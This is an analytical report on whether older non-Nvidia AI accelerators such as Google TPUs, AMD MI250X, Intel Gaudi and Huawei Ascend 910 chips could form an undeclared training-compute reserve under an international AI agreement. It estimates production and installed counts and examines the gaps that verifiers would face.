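# Older non-Nvidia AI chips as a hidden reserve of training compute

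## The chips, the units and the question of a hidden reserve

Developers train large AI models on accelerators, chips that do the matrix arithmetic of AI much faster than ordinary processors. Nvidia sells the most, but Google, AMD, Intel and Huawei also design accelerators, and all four had some in use by 2022. A model's training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train it, is a rough guide to how capable it will be. Training compute depends on chips, which inspectors can count, so several proposals for international agreements on AI rely on counting them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above a fixed amount of compute and requiring any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s to be kept in monitored buildings.

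Suppose a state signs an agreement of this kind and declares all its modern Nvidia chips, but not some halls of older accelerators from other makers. Slow chips can do the same computation as fast ones if there are more of them or they run for longer, so age alone does not determine whether the omission matters. The question is whether the old chips amount to a hidden reserve, meaning undeclared chips in working order, with the electricity, network and software to use them for training.

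### Eight older accelerators

Google's accelerators are called Tensor Processing Units, or TPUs. It kept the early generations in its own data centres, used them itself and rented out time on them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, notes that Google did not sell its chips directly. When TPU v4 launched, Data Center Dynamics (2022) reported that customers could get it only through Google Cloud. Jouppi and Swing (2023), who presented the chip for Google, wrote that the company was already using it at scale internally in 2020, two years before that launch. A company that builds chips for itself can evidently run them in large numbers well before outsiders have a product to count.

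AMD sells its Instinct accelerators as hardware, chiefly for scientific supercomputers. It launched the MI100 in November 2020 and the much larger MI250X a year later. AMD lists the MI100 at 184.6 trillion operations per second in FP16, the older 16-bit number format, but at only half that in bfloat16. The lower figure is more relevant for many large models, because bfloat16 covers a wider range of magnitudes and so makes training more stable.

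Habana Labs, which Intel owns, makes the Gaudi chips. *Intel Gaudi 3 AI Accelerator* (Kaplan, 2024) lists Gaudi 1 at 60 trillion operations per second and Gaudi 2 at 432, about seven times as many. Gaudi 2 came out in mid-2022, when Habana Labs published its *Habana Gaudi2 White Paper*.

Huawei launched the Ascend 910 in August 2019, and TSMC in Taiwan made it until American export controls stopped production in 2020. Huawei (2019) gave its speed as 256 trillion operations per second. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, later counted five models of the chip in Huawei's technical documents and found that the fastest appears to reach 320 trillion, so both figures are in use and both are correct.

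The table gives each chip's peak rate, the highest speed its maker states, at 16-bit precision in trillions of floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). Memory means high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the compute die and feeds it data fast enough to keep it busy. The TPU rates come from Google Cloud's *TPU v4* and *TPU v3*, except the v2 rate, which comes from The Next Platform.

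| Chip | Maker | Year | Peak 16-bit rate | H100-equivalents | Memory (GB) | Sold or rented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 | Google | 2017 | 46 | 0.05 | 16 | rented |
| TPU v3 | Google | 2018 | 123 | 0.12 | 32 | rented |
| TPU v4 | Google | 2020 | 275 | 0.28 | 32 | rented |
| MI100 | AMD | 2020 | 184.6 (bfloat16: 92.3) | 0.19 (0.09) | 32 | sold |
| MI250X | AMD | 2021 | 383 | 0.39 | 128 | sold |
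| Gaudi 1 | Intel | before 2022 | 60 | 0.06 | 32 | sold |
| Gaudi 2 | Intel | 2022 | 432 | 0.44 | 96 | sold |
| Ascend 910, first generation | Huawei | 2019 | 256 to 320 | 0.26 to 0.32 | 32 | sold |
| *For comparison:* H100 | Nvidia | 2022 | 989.5 | 1 | 80 | sold |

Four newer chips are borderline members of this group. Lynskey's *Ten Years of TPUs* dates Google's TPU v5e and v5p to 2023, which makes them newer than the H100. Intel's Gaudi 3 is faster on paper than an H100, so inspectors looking for H100s would be unlikely to ignore it. Kaplan gives its speed as 1,835 trillion FLOP/s, which Intel (2025) revised down to 1,678. Huawei's Ascend 910B, at up to 400 trillion FLOP/s, is only a quarter faster than the best first-generation Ascend 910, but Huawei redesigned it so that a Chinese factory could make it. Its supply continued after the supply of first-generation chips ended in 2020.

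Which chips count as old changes over time. Epoch AI assumes a typical lifespan of three to six years for Nvidia's data-centre chips. If other makers' chips last about as long, then by December 2026 every first-generation Ascend 910 is past that range, as are the early TPUs, while the MI250X is near the end of it and the TPU v5 chips have just entered it. Huawei has released several successors to the 910, and Lockwood, who keeps a public record of the Ascend line, reports that one of them, the Ascend 950, was in commercial use by September 2026. The old chips may still be usable, because the lifespan is only a rough planning figure and a state that wanted a reserve could keep running chips that a business would replace.

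### Counts and names that mislead

An MI250X is one package with two compute dies, which AMD calls Graphics Compute Dies (GCDs). Each GCD has 64 GB of memory, half the package's total (Smith and James, 2022, *AMD Instinct MI200 Series Accelerator and Node Architectures*). Software treats a GCD as a separate GPU (a graphics processing unit, the type of chip that AMD and Nvidia adapted for AI), and so do many authors. Yin, Bose and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Study of Large Language Model Architectures on Frontier*, trained language models on Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Frontier has 9,408 nodes with four MI250X in each, for a total of 37,632 packages, which Yin and colleagues count as 75,264 "effective GPUs".

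Multiplying the larger number by AMD's 383 trillion FLOP/s, the rate for a whole package, gives Frontier a peak of 28.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, twice the real 14.4 × 10¹⁸. The same mistake can also understate performance. In the same tests, the best training speed was 76 trillion FLOP/s per GCD. Dividing that by the whole-package rate gives 20% of peak, but the correct figure, as Yin and colleagues report, is about 40%.

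TPUs have a similar problem. Google names a rented group of TPU v4 chips by its number of TensorCores, or processing cores. Each chip has two, so a "v4-8" has four chips. Google advertised TPU v2 at 180 trillion FLOP/s, but AnandTech's *Google Announces Cloud TPU v2 Beta Availability for Google Cloud Platform* makes clear that this was the speed of a four-chip board.

Huawei's naming is worse, because it can lead readers to confuse two generations of chip. The five first-generation models are the Ascend 910 A, 910 A Pro, 910 A Premium, 910 B and 910 B Pro. The redesigned chip of 2022, which is made in China, is the Ascend 910B, with no space, and its models run from 910B1 to 910B4. CSET found one Chinese server on sale with a choice of the 910 A, 910 B or 910 B Pro, all first-generation chips, and traced such servers to public computing centres in Changsha, Chongqing and Guizhou. A careless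 reader would assume that some of those servers contain the newer chip.

The number of active cores and the date help distinguish first-generation chips from the redesigned 910B. First-generation chips have 30 to 32 active cores, while the 910B has 20 to 25 and does not appear in Huawei's documentation before October 2022. Speed and memory are less reliable because the slowest 910B model, the 910B4, has 32 GB of memory and a peak rate of 280 trillion FLOP/s, which is below that of the best first-generation chip.

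### From chips to training runs

Two formulas connect a stock of chips to the models that it could produce. The compute available from a group of chips is

available compute (FLOP) = number of chips × peak rate × utilisation × seconds

where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation and utilisation is the share of the peak rate that a training run achieves. Makers publish the peak rate. Utilisation has to come from measurement, and it depends on the software, the network and the model as much as on the chip.

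The compute that a model needs is

compute needed (FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments in the training text. The six comes from counting. As the model reads a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which is two operations. Training then works backwards through the model to find out how the output depends on each parameter and on each intermediate result, and this costs about twice as much again, four operations more. The rule is for dense models, in which every parameter acts on every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for any one token, only those count. The rule also leaves out some of the work of relating tokens to each other, which becomes significant for very long texts.

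Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 4.2 × 10²² FLOP. A thousand MI250X at 40% utilisation deliver 1,000 × (383 × 10¹²) × 0.4, or about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and finish in a little over three days. If the "thousand GPUs" are GCDs, each of which is half an MI250X, the run takes more than six days.

Neither formula includes a penalty for slow chips. The penalty comes through lower utilisation, and limited memory is one reason for it. With the usual training methods, a model needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter for its weights and the running totals kept during training, so a 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 112 GB before any text goes in. The two GCDs in one MI250X can hold that between them, but it would take at least four chips with 32 GB each, or seven TPU v2s. When more chips share one copy of a model, they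 spend more time passing results to one another instead of calculating.

### H100-equivalents

Adding up chips of different makes requires a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent. Here that means a chip's peak 16-bit rate divided by an H100's, which is about 990 trillion FLOP/s. The fastest first-generation Ascend 910 peaks at 320 trillion FLOP/s, or about 0.32 H100-equivalents, and an MI250X at 383 trillion, or about 0.39. Fifty of those Ascends would just exceed the 16 H100-equivalents that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored sites.

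NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, with an asterisk. Tom's Hardware's *Intel launches Gaudi 3 accelerator for AI* gives both of the chip's rates and marks the higher one "with sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips numbers that the developer has set to zero in a fixed pattern. The rate for ordinary, or dense, training is 989 trillion FLOP/s. Dividing older chips' rates by the advertised figure would make every older chip look half as useful as it is.

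A larger distortion comes from 8-bit arithmetic, and it affects the best-known public estimates. *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips* (You and Owen, October 2024) based the H100-equivalent on 16-bit rates. Epoch AI, which published that work, has since changed the definition. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (Epoch AI, 2026) divides a chip's dense 8-bit rate by the H100's. If a chip has no 8-bit mode, Epoch uses the 16-bit rate instead.

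An H100 runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. The MI250X and TPU v4 run no faster at 8 bits (AMD lists 383 trillion operations per second for the MI250X at both), and Google lists no 8-bit rate for the TPU v3. All three lose half their value under Epoch's definition, which takes the MI250X from 0.39 to 0.19. The MI100 loses the largest share of its value, falling from 0.19 to 0.05, because its 8-bit rate is half its FP16 rate. Gaudi 2 and the Ascend 910 do double their speed, so their values don't change. The choice of definition therefore affects how the chips rank. On Huawei's launch figures, an Ascend 910 is worth 0.26 under either definition, which puts it ahead of the MI250X in 8-bit terms even though the MI250X is 50% faster at 16-bit work.

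The 16-bit unit suits a reserve of old chips better than the 8-bit unit, because these chips mostly train in 16 bits. Google describes the 8-bit mode of the TPU v4 as a help with inference, the running of finished models. The 8-bit unit would give a fair ratio if a state wanted to compare old chips with a modern fleet training in 8-bit formats, as recent chips can. The 16-bit unit is still only a ratio of advertised speeds. Epoch AI considers such conversions most accurate for training, where it says arithmetic is usually the bottleneck, but Yin and colleagues report that communication between chips was the bottleneck on Frontier.

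### Four conditions for a hidden reserve

Older accelerators make a hidden reserve only if four things are true at once:

1. The chips exist, in working order.
2. The state controls them.
3. They can train a useful model.
4. Verifiers do not know of them.

Evidence that the chips exist comes mostly from sales models, in which outsiders infer unit numbers from financial figures. For Google, Epoch estimates spending on TPUs and divides it by a modelled price per chip. For Huawei, it combines industry analysts' volume estimates. Epoch's dataset covers six chip designers but not Intel, so counting Intel's Gaudi chips requires other sources. Registers of installed machines give a minimum count, and teardowns, in which engineers open a chip to see who made its parts, help to show whether more could be produced.

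Control depends first on whether the maker sold the chip or rented it out. A buyer of MI250X or Ascend servers possesses them and can move them, while a Google Cloud customer can use a TPU only as long as Google allows it. A reserve of TPUs would therefore require Google's cooperation, or a government able to compel it. Machine registers also provide evidence about control, because they list the owner and the site.

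Speed tests, software documents and completed training runs help show whether the chips can train anything useful. Speed tests give the utilisation figure for the first formula. Software documents show whether the maker still maintains the drivers, compilers and libraries that a run needs. A completed run is the most convincing evidence because everything had to work together for weeks, but it shows what a particular team could do with the software available at the time.

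Evidence that chips exist and are under someone's control tends to weaken the case for the fourth condition, that they are hidden. Frontier is the best-documented collection of MI250X chips anywhere, so no part of it could be secret. A real hidden reserve would consist of chips with little documentation.

How thin it would have to be depends on the inspectors' methods. Scher and colleagues would combine supply-chain tracking with mandatory reporting, power monitoring, challenge inspections and whistleblowers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds data-centre suppliers' records and satellite or aerial images, including infrared. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would put more weight on tracking chips than on searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and developers can increasingly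 spread one training run over many sites. That plan is sound for chips that have not yet left the factory, but the older accelerators left years ago without being inspected, so a verifier has to rely on declarations, sales records and searches to find them.

A chip can also go uncounted without being hidden. Scher and Thiergart expect verifiers to class certain chips as "AI chips" and exclude the rest, as American export controls do. If the definition depends on speed per chip, it could exclude a TPU v2 or a Gaudi 1, which has about a twentieth of the speed of an H100. Scher and Thiergart also warn that verifiers may have to monitor even fairly small data centres, because several groups of around 5,000 chips might carry out a large training run together.

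## Production estimates: how many chips were made

A verifier would want to know how many older accelerators exist to work out how many are missing from a state's declaration. Google, AMD, Intel and Huawei do not publish unit totals for the older chips. The best-known estimates are in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database organised by chip and quarter. Its figures are much less certain for old chips than for new ones.

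### Google's chips, counted through Broadcom

Google designs its TPUs but buys them from Broadcom, a chip company that turns the design into a physical layout and orders the manufacturing from TSMC. Epoch AI starts its estimate from Broadcom's quarterly reports of AI semiconductor revenue, which totaled $12.2 billion in the company's 2024 financial year. Some of that came from networking products, but Broadcom's managers have said that custom accelerators bring in 65 to 70%, or roughly $8 to $8.5 billion. The two main buyers were Google and Meta. Meta had to disclose its spending with Broadcom because Broadcom's chief executive sits on Meta's board. It spent about $987 million that year, which leaves about $7 to $7.5 billion for Google.

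The next step is to divide by the price of a chip, which is also secret. Epoch adds up the estimated costs of the compute die, the high-bandwidth memory, the packaging, and the power delivery and assembly. For a TPU v4 these come to between $1,100 and $1,500. It then adds Broadcom's profit using

price = cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

so that at a 60% margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. Epoch assumes a margin of 55 to 70% for Broadcom's 2023 financial year and arrives at a TPU v4 price of $2,700 to $4,500, with a median of about $3,400.

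Google often buys more than one type of TPU at once, so Epoch also has to split the spending between them. It has little evidence for the split beyond launch dates and conversations with experts, who say that Google's suppliers switch quickly from one generation to the next. For the first quarter of 2023, Epoch's figures imply that Google spent about $530 million on TPUs, including $403 million (76%) on the v4. Dividing the v4 spending by the median price gives 119,000 chips. If the v4 had accounted for only half of the total spending, the estimate would be 78,000.

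Epoch handles this uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a value for each input from its plausible range, computes the number of chips, and repeats this many times. Epoch reports the median and the range containing the middle 90% of results, which for that quarter is 85,000 to 160,000 chips.

That range depends on assumptions about the mix of generations and Broadcom's margins, which Epoch AI revised in January 2026 after experts commented on them. It removed the TPU v3 from its 2022 estimates, moved the v5e to an earlier date and the v6e to a later one, and assumed faster switches between generations. The estimated number of TPUs rose by only 5%, but their combined computing capacity rose by 36%. The total number of TPUs therefore seems less sensitive to these assumptions than the split between generations, which determines the number of old chips.

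Epoch AI's quarterly median estimates add up to about 262,500 TPU v4 chips made between the end of October 2022 and September 2023, when production stopped. The low and high estimates add up to 174,000 and 364,000, but this range is probably a little too wide because errors in different quarters should partly cancel. At 16-bit precision, the median total is equivalent to 73,000 H100s. Epoch also estimates production of about 30,300 TPU v4i chips, a version for inference only. The v4i has half the v4's memory, according to Jouppi and Swing, and would add little to a reserve meant for training.

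The TPU v4 figure covers only the last eleven months of production, though Google was already using the chip at scale in 2020. TechSpot reports that TechInsights, a semiconductor research firm, found that the TPU business grew significantly in 2021 because of the v4. There is no published unit count for those earlier years. If, for example, Google bought the v4 from January 2021 to September 2022 at half the rate of early 2023, that would add about 420,000 chips. The true number could be far from this, but the uncounted TPU v4s may well outnumber the counted ones.

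Other analysts' totals offer a partial check on Epoch's estimates. TechInsights estimated that Google shipped 2 million TPUs of all kinds in 2023, according to CRN's *Google Was The Third Biggest Data Center Processor Supplier Last Year*, while Epoch's figures for that year add up to 1.02 million. Both worked from Broadcom's revenue, yet their totals differ by a factor of about two. The gap is smaller for 2024. A DIGITIMES Research projection in Weng's *Google TPUs to achieve over 70% share* works out at 2.55 million TPUs, compared with Epoch's 2.19 million. However, production of the v4 had ended by then, so the closer agreement applies only to newer chips.

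There is no sound estimate of how many TPU v2 and v3 chips Google made. The only early figure Google has given is for the first TPU, a 2015 chip that could run models but not train them. BOND, an investment firm, quotes the Google engineer Andy Swing as saying that his team expected to build fewer than 10,000 and built more than 100,000. This figure is little help in estimating v2 and v3 production, though it is a reason not to assume that early TPUs were rare.

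### AMD and Intel

Analysts and the press report prices for AMD's accelerators, so Epoch AI doesn't need to estimate them from the cost of parts. But AMD reports revenue from its Instinct accelerators together with revenue from server processors. Epoch therefore relies on AMD's statements that Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024 and that revenue from the newer MI300 chips passed $1 billion in the second quarter of that year. It splits the revenue by quarter and model, then divides by each model's price to estimate the number of chips. It puts the price of an MI250X at $8,000 to $12,000.

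The estimate for 2024 is about 45,000 MI250X chips, or 25,000 to 68,000 if the low and high ends of the quarterly ranges are summed. That is about 9% of the AI chips AMD sold that year. Two thirds of them came in the first quarter, and by the fourth quarter the MI250X made up only 2% of AMD's AI chip units.

Most MI250X sales probably came before Epoch's AMD series begins in January 2024, more than two years after the chip's launch. The Frontier supercomputer alone contains 37,632, all installed before the series begins and nearly as many as Epoch counts for the whole of 2024. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Data Center GPUs Shipments Reached Almost 4 Million in 2023* gives TechInsights' total of 3.85 million data-centre GPUs for that year, of which Nvidia shipped 3.76 million. This leaves about 90,000 for AMD and Intel together, which is a rough ceiling on MI250X shipments in 2023. TechInsights' Nvidia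 figure is nearly three times Epoch's count of Nvidia's flagship chips that year, so it must include many lesser cards, and the number of MI250Xs was probably well below 90,000. Neither source gives a figure for the MI100.

Even recent AMD sales are hard to place by country. The research firm IDC counted about 160,000 AMD cards shipped in China in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026). That figure has no breakdown by model, so the cards could be of almost any type. Epoch considers it unclear whether AMD's main chip for that market, the MI308X, shipped in large numbers before US export controls blocked it in April 2025.

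Intel's Gaudi has a sales record but no unit count. Intel missed its target of $500 million in Gaudi sales for 2024. Late that year it told investors to expect 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, worth about $3 billion, which implies a price of $12,000 to $15,000 each. At that price, $500 million would buy 33,000 to 42,000 chips. Gaudi 2 presumably cost less, so Intel could have sold more chips than that despite missing the target, but the number is probably in the tens of thousands.

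In mid-2025 Intel disclosed $361 million of write-offs on Gaudi inventory, and Epoch found no separate Gaudi revenue figure after that. Epoch therefore doubts that Intel met its 2025 guidance. A write-off means a company no longer expects to recover the recorded value of its stock. The figure does not show which generation of Gaudi was involved, how many finished chips there were or what became of them. A verifier would have reason to ask about these chips, since unsold chips do not appear in any customer's records.

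Even less is known about sales of Gaudi 1 and early sales of Gaudi 2. TechInsights estimated that designers of data-centre accelerators other than Nvidia and Google together shipped 500,000 chips in 2023, according to CRN. That total includes Amazon's and AMD's chips as well as Intel's, so it sets only a loose upper limit on Gaudi shipments that year.

### Huawei's missing years

There is no reliable public figure for how many first-generation Ascend 910 chips were made. TSMC made their compute dies from 2019 to September 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. The two million in the headline refers to a later purchase for the redesigned generation. The short production run limits how many first-generation chips could have been made, but estimating the number would require knowing how many dies TSMC made each month.

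One forecast for 2025 appears to include the old chip. Wccftech quotes Mizuho analyst Vijay Rakesh as expecting "910a/b/c potentially at 700k+ units" that year, where "910a" presumably means the first generation. TechNode also lists that chip in the forecast, but neither report splits the total by model. Nearly all of the 700,000 must be newer chips, because TSMC had stopped making the first-generation die almost five years earlier.

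For Huawei, Epoch chooses between other analysts' unit figures instead of modelling revenue. Its estimates start in 2024 because less information is available for earlier years and the vast majority of Ascends are probably less than two years old. They leave out the first generation and any 910Bs made before 2024.

The 910B and 910C will be the next Huawei chips to count as old. The 910C combines two 910B dies in one package. A 910B sold in 2024 will reach the lower end of Epoch AI's three-to-six-year lifespan in 2027. The table shows the estimates Epoch collected from the research firms SemiAnalysis and Bernstein, the press and the US Commerce Department, along with the figure Epoch chose.

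| Estimate by | 910B, 2024 | 910C, 2024 | 910B, 2025 | 910C, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 450,000 | 50,000 | 152,000 | 653,000 |
| Bernstein | 450,000 | – | 350,000 | 350,000 |
| 36Kr | 400,000 | – | – | – |
| Financial Times | 200,000 | – | – | – |
| Bloomberg | – | – | – | 300,000 |
| US Commerce Department | – | – | 200,000 (all Ascends) | |
| Epoch AI | 400,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 | 600,000 |

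The Commerce Department's figure is so low that Epoch suspects it covers only chips made entirely in China. Most other totals for 2025 are similar. The Wall Street Journal expected 800,000, according to XPU.pub's *Huawei Ascend 910*, and IDC counted about 812,000 after the year ended, according to Khaleej Times. Analysts read one another's work, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent.

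The estimates differ more in computing power than in chip count because they disagree about the mix of 910Bs and 910Cs. At 16-bit precision, a 910B is worth about 0.32 H100-equivalents and a 910C about 0.81. SemiAnalysis's chips for 2025 would therefore add up to about 577,000 H100-equivalents and Bernstein's to 396,000, so a 15% difference in the number of chips becomes a 46% difference in computing power. Epoch AI prefers SemiAnalysis's 910C estimate because SemiAnalysis's work is much more detailed, whereas the other figures are public only through news reports. Epoch gives ranges for its quarterly Huawei figures but warns readers not to take the ranges too literally, because no revenue model supports them.

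Huawei continued to produce the 910C after 2025. In a later study of Huawei's output, Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 was 1.5 million Ascend chips of all types, of which 430,000 were 910Cs built with memory left over from earlier purchases.

### When a small share is still too large

Epoch AI's estimates start in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google (with a few weeks of late 2022) and 2024 for everyone else. Epoch AI says it doesn't go back further because information is scarcer for earlier years and because sales have grown so fast that the last two years of shipments make up most of the world's computing capacity, even assuming no chips wear out.

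The second reason is sound for Epoch's purpose. Epoch AI finds that AI compute sold has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If growth is steady at a factor of g per year, the share of all compute ever sold that is more than n years old is 1/gⁿ. With g = 3.3, chips more than two years old make up 9% of the total, and chips more than four years old make up 0.8%.

Under an agreement with a fixed limit, even 0.8% of the total could matter, because the total is very large. Epoch estimates that makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. On the trend above, about 170,000 of those would date from before 2022. Epoch's range for the growth rate, 2.7 to 4.1, gives a range of 70,000 to 380,000, and the number would be higher if growth was slower before 2022 than after it. Most of this would be Nvidia's. But if just one hundredth of the 170,000 were older accelerators from other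 makers in a single undeclared group, that group would have 1,700 H100-equivalents, over a hundred times Scher and colleagues' limit of 16.

The next table sets the unit estimates beside the number of chips that would exceed that limit, using peak 16-bit rates.

| Chip | Units in public estimates | Period covered | Chips needed to exceed 16 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 | none | – | 345 |
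| TPU v3 | none | – | 129 |
| TPU v4 | 262,500 (174,000 to 364,000) | October 2022 to September 2023 | 58 |
| MI100 | none | – | 86 (bfloat16: 172) |
| MI250X | 45,000 (25,000 to 68,000) | 2024 | 42 |
| Gaudi 1 | none | – | 264 |
| Gaudi 2 | none | – | 37 |
| Ascend 910, first generation | none | – | 50 to 62 |

Six of the eight chips have no public production estimate, and the estimates for the other two cover only part of their production. Filling in the missing years would be of limited help in finding hidden chips. A verifier could in principle take the number of chips made, subtract those that states have declared and those that owners have scrapped, and treat the remainder as possibly hidden. But Epoch tracks deliveries without deducting retired chips, so the verifier would need separate records of scrapped ones. The number of chips made is also too uncertain to give a useful remainder.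 The range for the TPU v4 spans 190,000 chips, equivalent to about 53,000 H100s, or 3,300 times the limit.

The subtraction is a little easier for TPUs than it looks from these numbers, because Google should have nearly all of them. Epoch AI assigns Google all the TPUs it counts. It assigns all Ascends to Chinese customers, having found no evidence of significant sales abroad, but does not say which customers. For the 910B in 2024, the highest and lowest estimates differ by 250,000 chips, or about 80,000 H100-equivalents. On Epoch's assumption, any extra chips in the higher estimate are in China.

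## Public records of installed machines: where the chips are and who controls them

Some owners publish which machines they run, and unlike sales estimates, these records show where the chips are. Adding up the machines gives a minimum count in which every chip has a known site and owner. This method works best for AMD's MI250X, because public laboratories bought so many of them. It works less well for Huawei's Ascend 910 and poorly for TPUs and Gaudi.

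### AMD's chips, counted from cores

The main public record is the TOP500, a list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers published every June and November. Owners enter a machine by submitting its speed on High Performance Linpack, a benchmark that solves a very large set of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. The June 2026 edition (Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues, 2026) lists each machine's owner, country, accelerator type and number of cores. It doesn't list the number of accelerators, but for most MI250X machines this can be calculated from the number of cores.

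These machines use the same type of node as Frontier. OLCF's *Frontier User Guide*, from the Oak Ridge facility that runs Frontier, describes a node as one 64-core processor and four MI250X, each with two GCDs of 110 compute units. If the register counts every compute unit as a core, then

cores per node = 64 + (8 × 110) = 944

LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, has 2,752,704 listed cores. At 944 cores per node, that is exactly 2,916 nodes, or 11,664 MI250X packages. The core count of every machine in the table below is divisible by 944, which would be very unlikely if the per-node figure were wrong.

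The core counts for HPC6 and LUMI come from Meuer and colleagues, those for Dardel and Frontier's test system from TOP500 (2026), and Adastra's from TOP500 (2024). TOP500's *Setonix* covers the Australian machine, and TOP500 also lists AMD's own machine. The Frontier row uses Oak Ridge's count of the whole machine.

| Machine | Owner or operator | Country | MI250X packages | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
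| Frontier | US Department of Energy | United States | 39,424 | 15,260 |
| HPC6 | Eni | Italy | 13,320 | 5,160 |
| LUMI | EuroHPC and CSC | Finland | 11,664 | 4,510 |
| Adastra | GENCI-CINES | France | 1,352 | 520 |
| Setonix | Pawsey Supercomputing Centre | Australia | 768 | 300 |
| Frontier test system | US Department of Energy | United States | 512 | 200 |
| Dardel | KTH Royal Institute of Technology | Sweden | 240 | 90 |
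| Unnamed machine in a QTS data centre | AMD | probably United States | 224 | 90 |
| **Total** | | | **67,504** | **26,100** |

Frontier has grown since Yin and colleagues counted its chips. Holmen (2024), a lecture for a supercomputing course run by Argonne National Laboratory, listed 9,408 nodes in 74 cabinets. ATPESC (2025), from the next year's course, listed 9,856 nodes in 77 cabinets, which matches the user guide and Lockwood's figure of 39,424 packages. Another official description, OLCF's *Frontier (HPE Cray EX) Exascale Supercomputer*, still lists about 9,400 nodes.

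Official records of one of the world's most public computers differ by 448 nodes, or 1,792 packages. That is about 690 H100-equivalents, 43 times Scher and colleagues' limit of 16 H100-equivalents. Some of the extra nodes may have come from Oak Ridge's test systems, in which case the table counts up to 512 packages twice.

The table also omits Explorer-WUS3, a 445,440-core cluster in Microsoft's Azure cloud that the company entered in the TOP500 list in 2023. Unlike Frontier's nodes, each of its nodes has two 48-core processors and eight MI250X, so its core count implies 1,920 packages. The table can also undercount the machines it includes, because benchmark runs tend to leave out some nodes. Eni reports 13,888 packages for HPC6, and LUMI's operator reports 11,912 for LUMI.

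These corrections bring the total to about 70,200 packages, or 27,200 H100-equivalents. The five largest machines (Frontier, HPC6, LUMI, Explorer-WUS3 and Adastra) contain over 97% of the packages. About 60% of the chips are in the United States, 20% in Italy and 17% in Finland. None of the listed machines is in China. AMD said in 2022 that new American licensing rules would stop exports of its MI250 chips to China, though it expected the rules not to affect the older MI100.

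Governments have different degrees of control over these machines. The US Department of Energy owns Frontier and could change what it runs, but Holmen describes the Oak Ridge centre as one for unclassified computing, and outside researchers use Frontier every day and would notice if a large part of it became unavailable. EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing body, owns LUMI together with a group of countries, so Finland could not quietly take it over. HPC6 belongs to Eni, an oil and gas company whose largest shareholder is the Italian state. Of the three machines, HPC6 probably has the fewest outside users who might report a change.

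The MI100 is much rarer in public records. The best-known machine with MI100s was Spock, a small system on which Oak Ridge's programmers prepared for Frontier. Spock had 36 nodes with four MI100s each, 144 in total. That is 27 H100-equivalents at the FP16 rate but 13 at the bfloat16 rate, so Spock would exceed the limit of 16 only if the agreement specifies FP16.

### Google's pods

Google built TPUs for low-precision arithmetic, so they are a poor fit for the TOP500, whose benchmark requires 64-bit arithmetic. Outsiders get almost all their information about installed TPUs from Google.

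Google joins its TPUs into pods, groups of chips with their own dedicated network. At peak 16-bit rates, a full v2 pod of 256 chips is equivalent to about 12 H100s, a v3 pod of 1,024 chips to about 127, and a v4 pod of 4,096 chips to about 1,138. A full v2 pod would fall below Scher and colleagues' limit, while a v4 pod would be 71 times the limit.

Google has not published how many v2 or v3 pods it built. It has disclosed more about the v4. In 2022 it opened eight v4 pods to cloud customers at its data centre in Oklahoma and gave their combined peak as 9 exaflops, or 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The arithmetic agrees:

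8 pods × 4,096 chips × 275 × 10¹² FLOP/s ≈ 9.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s

Google's engineers wrote the following year that the company had deployed dozens of v4 pods, including those for customers. If "dozens" means at least 24, Google had at least 98,000 v4 chips, equivalent to about 27,000 H100s. These chips alone have as much computing power as all the MI250X chips in the public record.

Amin Vahdat, who leads Google's AI infrastructure, said in late 2025 that its seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were fully used. Those would be the v2 and v3, which date from 2017 and 2018. His statement is good evidence that these chips still work and that Google still finds them worth their electricity. It doesn't show how many remain, since it would be true of ten pods or a thousand. It also doesn't mean that the chips ran near their peak rates, because a cloud company normally counts a chip as used when a customer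 or an internal team has booked it.

Epoch AI assumes that Google owns all TPUs. It plans to revisit that assumption because Broadcom intends to sell some to outside customers such as Anthropic, but those sales involve new chips, not older ones. Epoch AI finds that Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs. Its figure for Google leaves out the v2, the v3 and the first v4 chips.

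The United States is best placed to obtain Google's help with a hidden reserve of old TPUs, by contract or by legal order. Google has also rented out v2 and v3 chips located in the Netherlands and Taiwan. A host government could in principle seize the hardware, but it would then have to run a private network and specialised software without Google, which maintains both. Other states could at most rent the use of old TPUs.

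The same arrangement makes verification depend heavily on one company. An inspector who could read Google's inventory would learn about nearly every old TPU in the world. If the United States and Google both wanted to omit some TPUs from it, no customer would have a purchase record to contradict them.

### Gaudi in a few known places

The best-documented Gaudi 1 machine is Voyager, at the San Diego Supercomputer Center in California. It has 336 chips, eight in each of its 42 training nodes. At 60 trillion FLOP/s per chip, that is 20 H100-equivalents, just over the limit of 16. Amazon also rents out Gaudi 1 chips in groups of eight through a service called DL1, launched in 2021, but has not published how many it bought. DL1 customers, like TPU customers, can use the chips but can't take them away.

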